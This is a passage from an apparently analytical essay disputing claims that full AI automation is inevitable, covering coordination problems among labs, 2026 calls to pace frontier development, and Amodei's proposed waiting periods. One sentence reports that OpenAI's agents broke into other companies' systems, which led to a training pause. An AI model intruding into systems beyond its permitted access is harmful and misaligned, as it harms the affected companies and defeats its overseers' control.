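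Drago thinks this shows that the founders of Mechanize doubt their own claim, because people who really thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Marx likewise called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled. This is Drago's weakest argument. As Cohen said of Marxists, an outcome can be certain because people will work for it, and the founders of Mechanize also want automation to come sooner. Even if they have a motive to promote the thesis, such as recruiting engineers, it could still be true.

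Believing that an outcome is inevitable also doesn't imply any particular course of action. Germany's Social Democrats thought socialism was inevitable and waited for it, while the founders of Mechanize think automation is inevitable and try to speed it up. People also put off death for as long as they can, though they know it is inevitable. So Barnett and colleagues need a separate argument that automation is good. They argue that it could bring great wealth, and cures that would extend billions of lives. *Water Above the Ocean* objects that this part is a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no evidence.

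The belief in inevitability mainly makes taking part feel harmless. If rivals are three months behind, a company that quits delays automation by about three months, which may not seem worth the sacrifice. But the case for hurrying assumes that three months matter, because cures that arrive sooner save more people. If they do, a three-month delay also matters, for example because it gives governments longer to prepare.

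The argument also works only for one company at a time. Each can truthfully say that its rivals would carry on without it, but each is also one of those rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The companies acting together, or a government with power over them, would not necessarily be equally helpless. Governments can change the economic incentives that Barnett and colleagues call "unavoidable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay by Amodei, points out that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others, so incentives are partly a choice.

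### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In 2026 many people in the industry began asking for this kind of cooperation. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to coordinate later and weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

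Some companies slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Axios reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If its closest rival is three months behind, the delay would cut Anthropic's lead by about half.

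In January, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he says the danger depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. He therefore treats the arrival of powerful AI as more or less settled and its consequences as open, which is much easier to defend than the view that everything is settled.

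He also proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself. If a company normally finishes a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

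Whether any of this becomes law is uncertain. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) says the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the plan but objects that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

### Does a delay refute the thesis?

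None of these events refutes the essay, which predicts that barriers will cause delays. Delays of six weeks or ninety days are compatible with eventual full automation. Anthropic's delay even looks like a small case of the stream going around a rock, since the company moved the training from November to January instead of canceling it.

A delay would count against the thesis if it changed the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose developers used the extra time to find reliable ways of controlling AI before they built systems that could automate all research, and without the delay would have found those methods only afterward. The same technologies would exist, but the claim that they arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose would be wrong on the point that matters most. It would be hard to prove that the delay changed the order, since nobody can observe what would have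 happened without it.

A long enough delay should count against the essay too, but the essay doesn't specify a length. Its authors didn't agree on the timing either. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports an earlier conversation in which Erdil expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to transform the economy, and Barnett 10 to 15. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation, as of November 2026, as 2040. That means he sees an even chance of full automation coming later, so an economy full of human workers in 2045 would hardly surprise him and wouldn't refute the essay.

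In the same conversation, Erdil argued that it was too early to pause AI, which makes sense only if a pause could achieve more at one time than at another. He also made forecasts that could be proved wrong much sooner. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
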